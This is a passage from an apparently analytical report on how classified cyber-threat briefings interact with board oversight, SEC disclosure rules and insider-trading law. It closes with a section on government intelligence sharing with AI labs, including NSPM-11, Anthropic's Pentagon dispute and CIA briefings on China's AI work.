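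Laster pointed out that if an officer neglects a duty and the directors have no reason to know, the directors can hold the officer to account without being liable themselves. If the neglect involves a classified warning, the directors may never find out about it. They can see what the officers bought, what it cost and whether an outside firm now finds fewer weaknesses in the network. But if the officers ignored a warning, the board may not know there was one. If the officers exaggerated a warning to pay for something they had wanted for years, the board would see only a permitted use of the fund.

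The board could require a second cleared officer from another department, such as the general counsel, to approve the spending, which would make exaggeration harder. But both officers would still work for the same chief executive, and a company with only one cleared employee can't do this.

### A sanitized summary

The security chief can also give every director a written summary with the secrets removed. It might state that new information has raised the risk to the engineering network from moderate to high, and that management wants $12 million to separate that network from the rest of the company.

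A cleared employee can't approve her own summary of a briefing for the board. The agency has to approve the wording, as it does for a tear line, the part of a report written for wider release. A paraphrase keeps the classification of its source, even if she deletes the names and addresses. Even writing that a risk has risen "from moderate to high" could be revealing if she did so a week after a briefing. If some directors have clearances, the board paper could have an unclassified body for everyone and a classified addendum that those directors read in an approved room.

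If the agency refuses to release anything, a contractor can formally challenge the classification. After 60 days without a written answer, the contractor asks the agency that oversees its security for help. After 120 days without a response, it may appeal to the interagency panel, which has a long queue. A board that meets every two months would have met about twice before the appeal began. The company must also be careful with an approved summary, because declassification is not permission to publish and shareholders can sometimes inspect board minutes.

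With a summary, all the directors at least read the same words, and they can ask the agency to confirm that it approved them. But approval means only that the summary gives away no secrets. Officials don't certify that it is complete or that $12 million is a sensible response. The directors also can't tell whether the missing details would have made them more or less worried.

### Asking the agency to clear a director

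A company can ask the agency to brief one director, perhaps with one-time access. The best candidate is independent of management and knows enough about computer security to question the briefer. Afterward, she can tell the other directors, in words the agency has approved, whether she supports management's request.

Clearing one director gives the board someone who has heard the briefing and does not report to the chief executive. The other directors still can't examine the reasons for her views. If she misunderstood the briefing, nobody else on the board can correct her, and she may have no notes to check.

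The company can't compel the agency to agree, and a director who is not a US citizen will rarely be eligible. That could divide a board with foreign members. Participants in the 2018 cyberattack exercise run by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Chertoff Group thought that companies with non-American directors or executives might find it harder to reconcile their business interests with US national security in a crisis. Secrecy would make this worse. Suppose the government wants a company to stop selling to a country, and only the American directors may hear why. Their foreign colleagues would have to accept the loss of revenue on the word of people whose government stands to benefit.

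### Government security committees

The NISPOM rule imposes the most developed arrangement on contractors with foreign owners. A contractor under a security control agreement, special security agreement, voting trust or proxy agreement must have a permanent board committee called a government security committee. Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. These trustees or proxy holders all join the board and act independently of the owner, who may keep a veto over major steps such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing.

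The committee normally consists of the trustees, proxy holders or outside directors, plus any cleared directors who are also company officers. The outsiders must be US citizens living in the United States, hold clearances at the company's level, and have no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner. The facility security officer advises the committee and attends its meetings. Management selects the security officer, but the committee's chair must approve the appointment and any replacement, so executives can't remove the officer for reporting problems without the chair's knowledge.

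The committee must make sure the company protects classified information and promptly investigates and reports violations of its security policies. Every year the chair sends the government a report on how the company has carried out its agreement. The report must describe any breaches, accidental or deliberate, and what the company did to prevent more of them. It also covers changes in ownership, structure and key personnel. Officials meet the committee at least once a year to discuss how well the arrangement is working.

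The government has wanted still more from these directors. In *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), the Defense Security Service accepted that the boards of companies under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) must "serve multiple masters". A board of only national security experts might follow every rule while the business failed, and a board of only executives might make money but lose secrets. The agency expected to turn down most nominees who already sat on more than three other boards. Outside directors were to visit sites and talk to security staff between quarterly meetings, and to explain each year what they had done about cyber and insider threats. The agency would withdraw its approval from any director who could no longer do the job.

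The agency's role is the main advantage over a committee like Lockheed's. Cleared officials can examine the committee's work and compare its report with their own inspections. Uncleared directors, including those who represent the foreign owner, can't do this themselves, but they know that someone outside the company has.

However, the officials mainly check that the company protects the government's secrets. They don't judge whether the directors spent the shareholders' money well after a warning, and they may be inclined to approve of a board that acted on a warning from the government. An American-owned company could set up a similar committee voluntarily, but the rule would not require any agency to review it.

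### Whether the board needs the reasons

Directors may not need the secret itself, only the level of risk and the amount of money involved. Few could interpret an internet address or a malware report, and boards routinely approve security budgets without seeing either. *Caremark* gives this view some support, because Allen wrote that management and the board should be able to reach informed judgments "each within its scope", and a board's scope does not normally include individual intrusions.

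Directors can ask for the evidence behind an ordinary request or hire a consultant to check it, even if they often choose not to. Executives know this, so they have a reason to ask only for what they can defend. When the evidence is classified, uncleared directors can't see it or have a consultant check it. The security chief may be sincere and still overrate a dramatic briefing, particularly if officials chose the evidence to persuade her. The board would see only a threat rating of "high" and a request for $12 million, and couldn't tell whether she had overrated the threat.

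How much it matters that the board hasn't heard the briefing depends on the decision. Separating the engineering network is often good practice anyway, so an outside firm could assess the plan without knowing about the briefing. The board could approve it on those grounds and treat the warning as a reason to hurry. Abandoning a merger, or closing a research center in a country that provides a fifth of the company's sales, is much harder to reverse, and there may be no public evidence to support it. For a decision like that, the board has good reason to insist that at least one independent director hear the briefing before the vote.

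Boards could also keep a record of the security chief's estimates. If the agency allowed it, she could attach a probability to each request, such as a 70 percent chance that intruders are in the engineering network, and the directors could compare these figures with what investigators later found. The record would take years to become useful, and some outcomes would stay secret, but it would give uncleared directors some evidence of how far to trust her when she calls a risk high.

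## What reaches investors in public filings

Directors without security clearances can question the security chief about her recommendations, but shareholders rely mostly on what the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies. The SEC requires companies to report serious cyberattacks within days but forbids them to put classified information in any filing.

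### What companies must report

Companies use Form 8-K to report major news between quarterly reports. Item 1.05 of the form requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) kept the courts' usual test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important to an investment decision. Nonfinancial harm, such as damage to the company's reputation, can be enough to make an incident material.

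The four days start when the company makes its determination, not when it discovers the attack, so it could gain time by putting off the decision. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". A company breaks this rule if it deliberately postpones a committee's meeting on the subject or rewrites its procedures so that the assessment takes longer. It also may not wait for complete information. If it knows that intruders have reached its most valuable data, it may know enough to decide before it learns everything they took.

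The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact. The SEC had proposed requiring more detail, including whether the attack was continuing and whether data had been stolen, but it dropped these items after commenters warned that too much information would help hackers. It also did not adopt a suggestion that companies explain how they learned of an attack. A company that found a breach after a tip from an agency can therefore file a complete report without mentioning the tip.

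Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of disclosure requirements, requires a company to describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risks, how its board oversees them and what part its managers play. The company must also state whether any of these risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. Someone at the company who has heard a classified warning may know that a plain "no" would be false.

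Companies must also maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting reportable information to the executives who decide what to disclose. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurer, nearly $500,000 because these procedures had failed. Its security staff had found a website flaw that exposed customers' documents. No secrecy law stopped them from telling the company's executives, but the executives did not know about the finding when they made public statements about the flaw months later.

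The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They also vouch for the company's disclosure controls. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives who willfully certify a report they know to be false can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A Form 8-K requires no such certification, but the disclosure controls must cover it.

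### Proposals to weaken the rules

Item 1.05 and Item 106 were still in force in early December 2026, but the SEC was considering changes to its disclosure rules. Its chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K in January. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) asked for comments by April 13 on how to obtain material information without making companies disclose immaterial information.

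Five trade associations representing banks and securities firms replied that the SEC should rescind both items, or narrow them and add legal protection for forward-looking statements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's blog, freewritings.law. The SEC had already received a petition to rescind Item 1.05, the *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. The associations argued that companies have to report too early, which gives investors less useful information and exposes companies to lawsuits over incomplete statements. They said companies would still disclose material incidents without the rules, under the SEC's general requirements and Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, LexBlog reported. But the SEC adopted the 2023 rules because it found that companies were underreporting incidents despite its earlier guidance.

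*Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the same groups were asking Congress to keep a law on confidential threat sharing, presumably the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The two requests are consistent, since together they would let banks keep telling the government about attacks in confidence and give them more say over when investors found out.

SEC officials have also discussed simplifying Item 106, partly to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. The agency planned to propose a broader "rationalization" of disclosure in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026), but it does not appear to have done so by early December. In November it issued a different proposal,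 *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which would amend several items of Regulation S-K but not Item 106.

### Leaving out classified information

Under SEC Rule 0-6, which dates from 1968, companies may not file documents with the SEC or a stock exchange that contain information a federal agency has classified under an executive order. The rule, titled *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies "any requirement to the contrary notwithstanding", so it takes priority over Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents.

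Before omitting a passage from a filing, the company must submit the information to the responsible agency. The agency then states in writing that the information is classified, or that officials are still deciding, and the company files this statement in place of what it left out. If the agency approves a version for release, its written approval also goes to the SEC. The company may rely on these statements, which protects it if the agency turns out to have been wrong.

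Rule 0-6 falls under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs companies' regular reports. Securities Act Rule 171 has the same title and almost the same wording, but it covers the sale of new securities. It applies to prospectuses and any other document used in an offering, so an executive could not put a classified warning on a slide for investors, even if the company never filed it.

Neither rule lets a company withhold its own unclassified information just because it is sensitive, so neither covers the company's ordinary server logs, which the government cannot classify.

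Industry groups raised the issue of classified threat information while the SEC was writing the 2023 rules. An electric utility association said its members may hold threat information from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA, which might make disclosure impossible. An aerospace association warned that a filing could alert hackers whom the intelligence agencies were secretly watching. In a footnote, the SEC said that a company should comply with Rule 0-6 if information it would otherwise report under Item 1.05 or Item 106 is classified. It added that this is separate from the attorney general's power to delay a report.

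### Secret accounting records

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act is a narrower exception that covers accounting. Public companies must normally keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls, but a company that secretly builds a satellite for an intelligence agency might expose the project by recording the payments accurately. Section 13(b)(3) therefore protects people from liability under those two requirements when they cooperate with an agency on a national security matter.

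The protection applies only if the head of the agency, acting under presidential authority, issues a specific written directive that sets out the facts justifying it. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it, and the agency must send the congressional intelligence committees an annual summary of its directives. In 2006 President George W. Bush assigned his role in authorizing the directives to the Director of National Intelligence.

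A classified briefing is not a directive under Section 13(b)(3). A company that spends $12 million to separate its engineering network after a warning can truthfully record the money as security spending. Section 13(b)(3) also does not excuse a company from Item 1.05 or the laws against fraud.

### Delay by the attorney general

Disclosing a breach can be dangerous even if nothing about it is classified. Item 1.05 allows a company to delay its report if the attorney general determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. Other agencies can ask the attorney general to make that determination but cannot order a delay.

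AT&T, for example, learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied records of nearly all its wireless customers' calls and texts from about six months of 2022. The Justice Department approved delays in public disclosure on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T filed its report on July 12.

The delay and Rule 0-6 work quite differently:

| | Omission under Rule 0-6 | Delay under Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency has classified the information | Disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
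| Who decides | The agency responsible for the information | The attorney general |
| Duration | No time limit while the information stays classified | Up to 30 days, then up to 30 more, then up to 60 more in extraordinary circumstances |
| What the company holds back | Only the classified information | The whole Item 1.05 report |
| Filings covered | Everything filed with the SEC or a stock exchange | The Item 1.05 report |

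The last 60 days of the delay are available only for national security reasons. To wait more than 120 days in total, the company needs an order from the SEC. A classified fact can easily stay secret for ten years, so an agency that wants to hide a breach for as long as it watches the hackers can't count on the delay lasting long enough.

### When only one employee knows

In an earlier example, a security chief learned in a Secret briefing that a foreign state was copying her company's designs. In one version of it, her staff search the logs and find nothing, and she is the only person at the company with a clearance.

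The company has probably not determined whether the theft is material. The SEC lets each company choose who decides, whether the board, a committee or one or more officers, and says companies should try to give those people enough information. If the decision belongs to a committee of uncleared executives, she isn't allowed to tell them about the theft, so they have made no determination and the four days to file have not begun.

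There are good grounds for thinking that the company has not broken Item 1.05, although the point seems untested in court. A shareholder might argue that the company discovered the theft when its briefed employee did and then delayed unreasonably, because the law generally treats what employees learn on the job as known to their employer. But the *Restatement of Agency*, the summary of the law that the Delaware court relied on in the McDonald's case, makes an exception for facts that an employee has a duty to someone else not to disclose to the employer. Her agreement with the government seems to create that duty. The SEC's rules also require companies to report only information that is known or reasonably available to them.

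The company's position is weaker if the security chief or a cleared chief executive makes the materiality decision, because that person already knows about the theft. Rule 0-6 still forbids the company from filing a classified account of it. But read literally, the rule would have the company file a Form 8-K containing an agency's statement that it had classified the details of an incident. Any hacker who read it would know that the government had found something. The agency might also classify the existence of the incident, and then even the statement would reveal a secret. The rule was written in 1968, long before there was a form devoted to cyberattacks, and does not resolve this. A company in this position needs a cleared securities lawyer and an early conversation with the agency.

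### Whether executives can sign in good faith

Executives who have not heard the secret can sign the certificate in good faith, because they certify the report based on their own knowledge. Their claim of good faith would be weaker if they had told the security chief to attend briefings alone so that they would not learn the secret.

Disclosure controls exist to move information that a company must disclose. Rule 0-6 forbids the company to disclose a classified warning, so controls that don't deliver the warning to uncleared executives have not failed in their purpose. Courts may also tolerate some honest mistakes. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claim that SolarWinds had deficient disclosure controls, holding that misjudging the seriousness of two incidents did not show that the system was defective.

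Suppose a company's draft annual report states that no cyber risk has materially affected it, but its cleared chief executive knows from a briefing about a theft that makes this false. Rule 0-6 requires her to leave out the theft, but it does not permit a false statement. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, in part for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions that had taken gigabytes of its data.

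She could have the sentence removed or reworded, but she can't tell the uncleared lawyers why. Changing it only in the year when there is a secret could also attract attention, since analysts and perhaps hackers compare each annual report with the last. Using the same wording every year is safer, if it is true whether or not there is a secret. Item 106 complicates this by requiring the company to say whether such risks have had a material effect, so she may need the agency's help with the answer. Silence is less risky in private lawsuits than a misleading statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a private claim under the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can.

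At many companies, department heads, who may include the security chief, sign a statement to the chief executive each quarter confirming that they have reported everything relevant. If the security chief has just heard a classified warning she cannot share, an unqualified confirmation would be untrue. She could add an exception for information that the law forbids her to share. If she included it every quarter, even when she knew no secrets, her colleagues could not infer from it that she had received a warning.

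### A breach found in the company's own records

Most of these difficulties disappear if the company can prove the breach for itself. Suppose the security chief's staff run an agency-approved search and find that someone has copied design files from a server. The executives can read the logs, which are unclassified, and must decide without unreasonable delay whether the theft is material. If it is, they have four business days to report it, unless the attorney general grants a delay. They can't withhold the report merely because a secret briefing prompted the search.

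The filing would describe what the intruders took, when they took it and what the intrusion may cost, but not what the agency said about them. In January 2024, Hewlett Packard Enterprise reported under Item 1.05 that it "was notified" that a suspected Russian state group had broken into its email. It did not disclose whether the notice came from a government agency, a security company or another victim, and investors did not need to know.

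The classified information may still affect whether the breach seems material. To an uncleared committee, 40 gigabytes of copied files might look like the work of an ordinary criminal who will never understand them. The security chief may know that the thief works for a state that is financing the company's main competitor. She can't tell the committee this, but she can point out that the files are valuable and that nobody has ruled out a competitor's involvement. The SEC's guidance supports her, because it says doubts should be resolved in favor of investors.

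### Trading on a secret

Employees who know a material fact that the public doesn't must either disclose it or refrain from trading in the company's shares. A cleared employee who hears of a serious breach can't disclose it, so she can't trade. A disclosure delay granted by the attorney general does not lift this ban, as the SEC noted in 2023. Regulation FD, which generally stops companies from giving important news privately to favored investors, also still applies during the delay.

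With an ordinary breach, the ban on trading by employees who know about it usually ends when the company files its report. A classified breach may not become public for years, and an employee who knows about it may want to sell shares for an innocent reason, such as buying a house. Companies often require senior staff to get a lawyer's approval before trading, but an uncleared lawyer can't judge a fact he isn't allowed to hear. The simplest course is for the employee not to ask to trade. If the company instead puts her on a list of people barred from trading, it should do so without revealing who has been briefed.

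An employee can partly protect herself from insider trading liability by arranging stock sales in advance. SEC Rule 10b5-1 provides a defense for trades under a plan she adopted before learning the secret. Directors and officers must certify when they adopt a plan that they know of no material nonpublic information, so they cannot adopt one after a briefing that gave them such information.

Trading shares in other companies can also be a problem. At a briefing for a whole industry, an engineer might learn that hackers have crippled one of her employer's suppliers. Under *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), someone who is entrusted with confidential information and trades on it can be guilty of fraud even if they have no connection to the company whose shares they trade. Signers of SF 312 accept that the government is placing special trust in them, so prosecutors would have a strong argument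 that the engineer committed fraud if she used what she learned to trade the supplier's shares.

The company also trades in its own shares when it buys them back or issues new ones. If its cleared executives know of a devastating theft, it may have to postpone a share sale without telling the banks why. Rule 171 would keep the theft out of the prospectus, but it does not expressly protect the company from a claim that it defrauded the buyers.

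### The Nacchio case

Joseph Nacchio tried to use classified information as a defense to insider trading charges. He was the chief executive of Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, and he sold $52 million of its stock in 2001. Prosecutors indicted him on 42 counts in December 2005, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court orders new trial for Qwest ex-CEO* (2008), and a jury convicted him on 19 of them in April 2007. His lawyers' later petition to the Supreme Court (Mahoney, Ballenger and Seltzer, 2009) described the case against him as being that he sold while knowing of internal predictions and interim results that allegedly put Qwest at risk of missing its public revenue projections for 2001.

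Nacchio replied that he also had a secret reason for optimism: he had expected Qwest to receive top-secret government contracts, according to a newspaper summary quoted in Emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007). He claimed that Qwest lost government business because he had refused to help with surveillance of Americans. The trial judge ruled the classified defense irrelevant and kept the evidence from the jury.

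In March 2008 a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded a financial expert. But the panel's opinion, McConnell (2008), upheld the exclusion of the classified evidence. That evidence would not have helped Nacchio even if it proved everything he said, because he was using undisclosed good news to excuse trading on undisclosed bad news. The court held that a person who trades on the net effect of two material secrets breaks the law twice. It wrote that an insider who can't disclose material information because it is confidential "must abstain from trading" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *So much for relying on Valleywag*, 2008).

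The full court voted five to four to reinstate the conviction, holding that the judge had been entitled to exclude the expert (ABA Journal, *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Nacchio served several years in prison.

The courts ruled that the trades would not be excused even if the contracts existed or the government had punished the executive for refusing to spy on his customers. They did not decide whether either was true, though the case is often retold as if the punishment were established.

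A threat briefing would normally give secret bad news rather than good, so an executive who sold shares afterward would have even less of a defense than Nacchio. His case offers little guidance on whether a company must report a breach it knows about only from classified sources. The court told him to stop trading, which an individual can do without revealing anything, but a company has to keep filing reports.

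### What contractors tell investors about classified work

Defense contractors with secret programs have long had to tell investors that they cannot disclose some information. Lockheed Martin has stated in its annual reports for years that it can't specifically describe the classified part of its business, that its financial statements include the results of that work, and that the risks have generally not differed materially from those of its other government contracts. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the military and intelligence agencies, warns more plainly in its annual reports that investors are less able to evaluate its classified business because it is limited in what it can reveal about the programs, their risks and any disputes over them.

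Booz Allen's wording is more useful than Lockheed's, because Lockheed asks investors to accept a comparison they can't check. In July 2025, Lockheed reported a $950 million loss on a single classified aircraft program, which showed investors how much could depend on that comparison. They learned the size of the loss and which division was responsible, but not what Lockheed was building or exactly what had gone wrong, so they had little basis for judging whether it would happen again.

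Both companies' warnings concern contracts, which investors at least know exist. A classified warning about a company's own network is harder for investors to account for, because they may have no reason to suspect it exists. General warnings about hacking are common in other industries, and Johnson (2026) reported in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* that Anthropic included cybersecurity risks in its filing for a public offering. But a general warning that hackers may attack doesn't show whether an agency has told the company that it has already been hacked.

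A company with cleared staff could state every year that some employees may receive threat information from the government that they cannot share with its executives, directors or investors. The statement would be true whether or not anyone had received a warning, so hackers would learn nothing from it. Investors would still not know whether the company had been breached, but they would know that its filings might omit a breach that an employee had heard about.

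## What intelligence AI labs receive today

A trained AI model is largely a huge set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model, so AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, have good reason to want warnings about foreign spies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

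There is little public evidence about what intelligence AI labs receive. In June 2026 the White House issued a public memorandum ordering agencies to help protect the labs, but it only sets out plans. In December the Washington Post reported that the CIA was already briefing leading AI companies on China's AI work, though readers have to trust the reporters and their sources for this.

### Partnerships under the June 2026 memorandum

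The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. Section 4(c) deals with protecting the companies that build it. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA's part goes through its AI Security Center, which the agency set up in 2023 inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. These partnerships may include:

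- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies can't undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centers;
- technical support similar to what the defense industrial base gets.

Section 4(c) names only one threat, "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A rival can do this through ordinary customer accounts, so a warning would probably concern particular accounts or patterns of use. The lab's records of those accounts are unclassified, and its staff could search them if an agency approved a question for them to ask.

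Because the partnerships only "may" include threat intelligence, agencies could comply by running red-team exercises and sharing no intelligence. Section 4(c) also doesn't mention security clearances or specify whether the intelligence would be classified. Most of what defense contractors receive from the Pentagon and the NSA is unclassified. A lab with similar support could get a steady supply of threat indicators without its employees signing SF 312, the nondisclosure agreement for classified information.

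Help with vetting is also different from a clearance, because a lab mainly wants to know whether it can trust an applicant with the lab's secrets rather than the government's. An agency could advise the lab on what to look for in an applicant's history, or perhaps check government records itself. If those records contained classified evidence that the applicant worked for a foreign intelligence service, the agency could tell a cleared employee at the lab, but that employee could not tell an uncleared hiring manager why the applicant should be rejected.

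The law firm Crowell notes that the partnerships are voluntary, like the AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse proposed in an executive order of June 2, 2026. Companies can choose whether to take part, but the agencies have to develop the partnerships. The memorandum creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a lab can't use it to force the agencies to share warnings.

It is less clear whether the NSA is allowed to help every lab. It generally can't enroll companies with no defense work, and agencies must carry out the memorandum within existing law. This may not be an obstacle for the biggest labs, since the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A smaller lab with no defense work might have to rely on the Energy Department or another agency.

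The 120-day deadline passed in early October 2026. Section 4(c) doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships or name the companies, so they could have met the deadline without the public knowing. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days. Agencies may therefore have unpublished instructions about the labs.

Another provision could give some lab employees access to classified information. Within the same 120 days, the Office of Personnel Management was to begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government to help with national security problems. Members would presumably need clearances for some of this work. Like the secondees at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a member who learned of a threat to her own lab could not simply tell the lab about it.

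### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A lab's access to warnings may also depend on its relations with the government. Those relations have been very bad for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In a statement about its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. It had insisted that the military not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

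In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic said the government had historically reserved for US adversaries. In a March court filing, government lawyers called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security".

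Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which keeps the company out of military contracts. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By October, Anthropic had asked the full court to reconsider that ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

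A company in this position could also lose its other national security contracts under Section 3(b) of NSPM-11. The section directs the heads of the defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or stop the military from using it, without the government's approval. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but it may well have been written with the dispute in mind.

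An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year where national security requires it, and must personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The possible grounds include "threat intelligence sharing", which could cover information going in either direction. An agency might want to keep warning a company about spies, or to keep hearing from a company that can see foreign hackers misusing its models.

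The waiver matters only if the sharing depends on a contract. Without one, the FBI can still call a company about an intrusion, and an agency can still give an executive one-time access to a classified briefing. As quoted by the Washington Examiner, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but did not order them to stop warning the company about hackers, although he added that the government "will not do business with them again".

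Losing contracts could still make classified warnings harder to receive. If some of Anthropic's staff hold clearances because of classified contracts, losing those contracts would remove the justification for the clearances. An agency could still clear people through Homeland Security's program for critical infrastructure or invite them for a day, but an official might hesitate to do this for a company the president has denounced.

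The government's refusal to buy Anthropic's models would be a poor reason to withhold a warning from the company. A foreign state that stole Claude's weights could use them against the United States whether or not the Pentagon was a customer. If the government believes advanced AI is important to national security, it has an interest in protecting Anthropic's models.

### The CIA's briefings on China's AI work

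The Washington Post reported on December 8, 2026 that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis with leading American AI companies. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the story's main findings. The briefings concern China's work on AI, and the CIA hopes they will help American companies stay ahead. The Post described the sharing as a significant shift. It appears to break with a long-standing policy against spy agencies giving American companies foreign trade secrets for a competitive advantage.

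Unless the CIA first lowered the classification, the people who heard the intelligence had to meet the usual conditions for access, including a need-to-know. Under Executive Order 13526, a need-to-know must relate to a lawful government function, so the CIA would have had to conclude that helping American labs keep their lead was one.

*The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), an essay published two months before the Post's story, explains why earlier governments thought otherwise. According to the essay, US intelligence agencies kept to the ban throughout the Cold War, and President Obama codified it in 2014 and tried to persuade China and other countries to adopt it. Washington generally avoided intervening in private markets, and giving secrets to selected companies would distort competition. The government also sponsored most of the technology that mattered to national security. American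 companies were ahead in many fields, so the United States had more to lose than to gain from making commercial spying acceptable.

The essay argues that these reasons no longer hold because national security increasingly depends on the private sector, and it points out that other countries never followed the American example. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recorded 224 cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. But these points answer only some of the old objections. Selected companies would still gain an advantage over the rest, and a large Chinese theft campaign doesn't prove that American companies would benefit much from stolen Chinese secrets.

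Obama's directive let agencies collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. That distinction left room for argument. An estimate of how many advanced chips a Chinese lab has obtained seems permissible, since officials need it to judge military risks and enforce export controls. Details of how the lab trains its models are a harder case, because they could reveal a military danger but also save an American competitor a year of research.

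NSPM-11 helps explain why agencies might have more of this intelligence to share. Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or "strategic competitiveness", and the secretary of state to plan how to share findings with allies and partners. It doesn't mention sharing them with AI labs, so the public text neither requires nor forbids the CIA's briefings.

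### Why these briefings are different from warnings about hackers

A briefing on a Chinese competitor may be of little use to a lab's security team. Staff can often test a warning about an intrusion into the lab's network by searching their own records, but they can't check a claim about a training run in Beijing this way. They also can't tell whether officials chose the most alarming evidence, which is a particular risk when the government wants American companies to move faster.

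The executives and researchers who decide what to build have more use for such a briefing, but they would struggle to act on it. Suppose a research director hears that a Chinese lab has had excellent results with a method her own team abandoned. She would want to restart the project, but she couldn't tell her team why, and even telling them to try the method again might reveal what she had heard. An approved question would not help much either, because the company may have no evidence of its own for her team to find, and the question could give away the Chinese lab's trade secret.

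The effects of leaving a company out also depend on the type of briefing. A lab that misses a warning about hackers may have its model weights stolen, but its American rivals gain little from having been warned. A lab left out of the CIA's briefings could fall behind the companies that attend them. The government would then be influencing which American labs succeed, and the labs left out might never know what the others had heard.

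Sometimes the same intelligence would serve both purposes. If the CIA discovered that a Chinese lab was running a stolen American model, it would have learned something important about both a competitor and a breach at home. The American lab's security team would need to know as soon as possible, even if the officials who discovered it had been looking into China's progress.

### Former intelligence officials at the labs

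*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans.

Some of the senior names are public. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA when it set up the AI Security Center, sits on OpenAI's board. In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. The same year, Anthropic created a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator.

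The labs may have hired these people to help win government contracts rather than to catch spies. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) describes a rush by the AI industry to recruit former intelligence officials and presents government contracts as a lifeline for companies whose market values may fall. Former officials can help win those contracts because they know how agencies buy things and whom to call. However, the corporate security and internal risk jobs that Constantin describes suggest that the labs want protection too. OpenAI has also put up "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit its Superintelligence Lab.

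Only some former intelligence officials keep a clearance after they leave, and those who do still need an official reason to see anything new. They can't share old secrets with a lab either, because their nondisclosure agreements last for life. Their experience can still help, because someone who used to write threat reports will know what to ask in a briefing and how much confidence an analyst's wording conveys.

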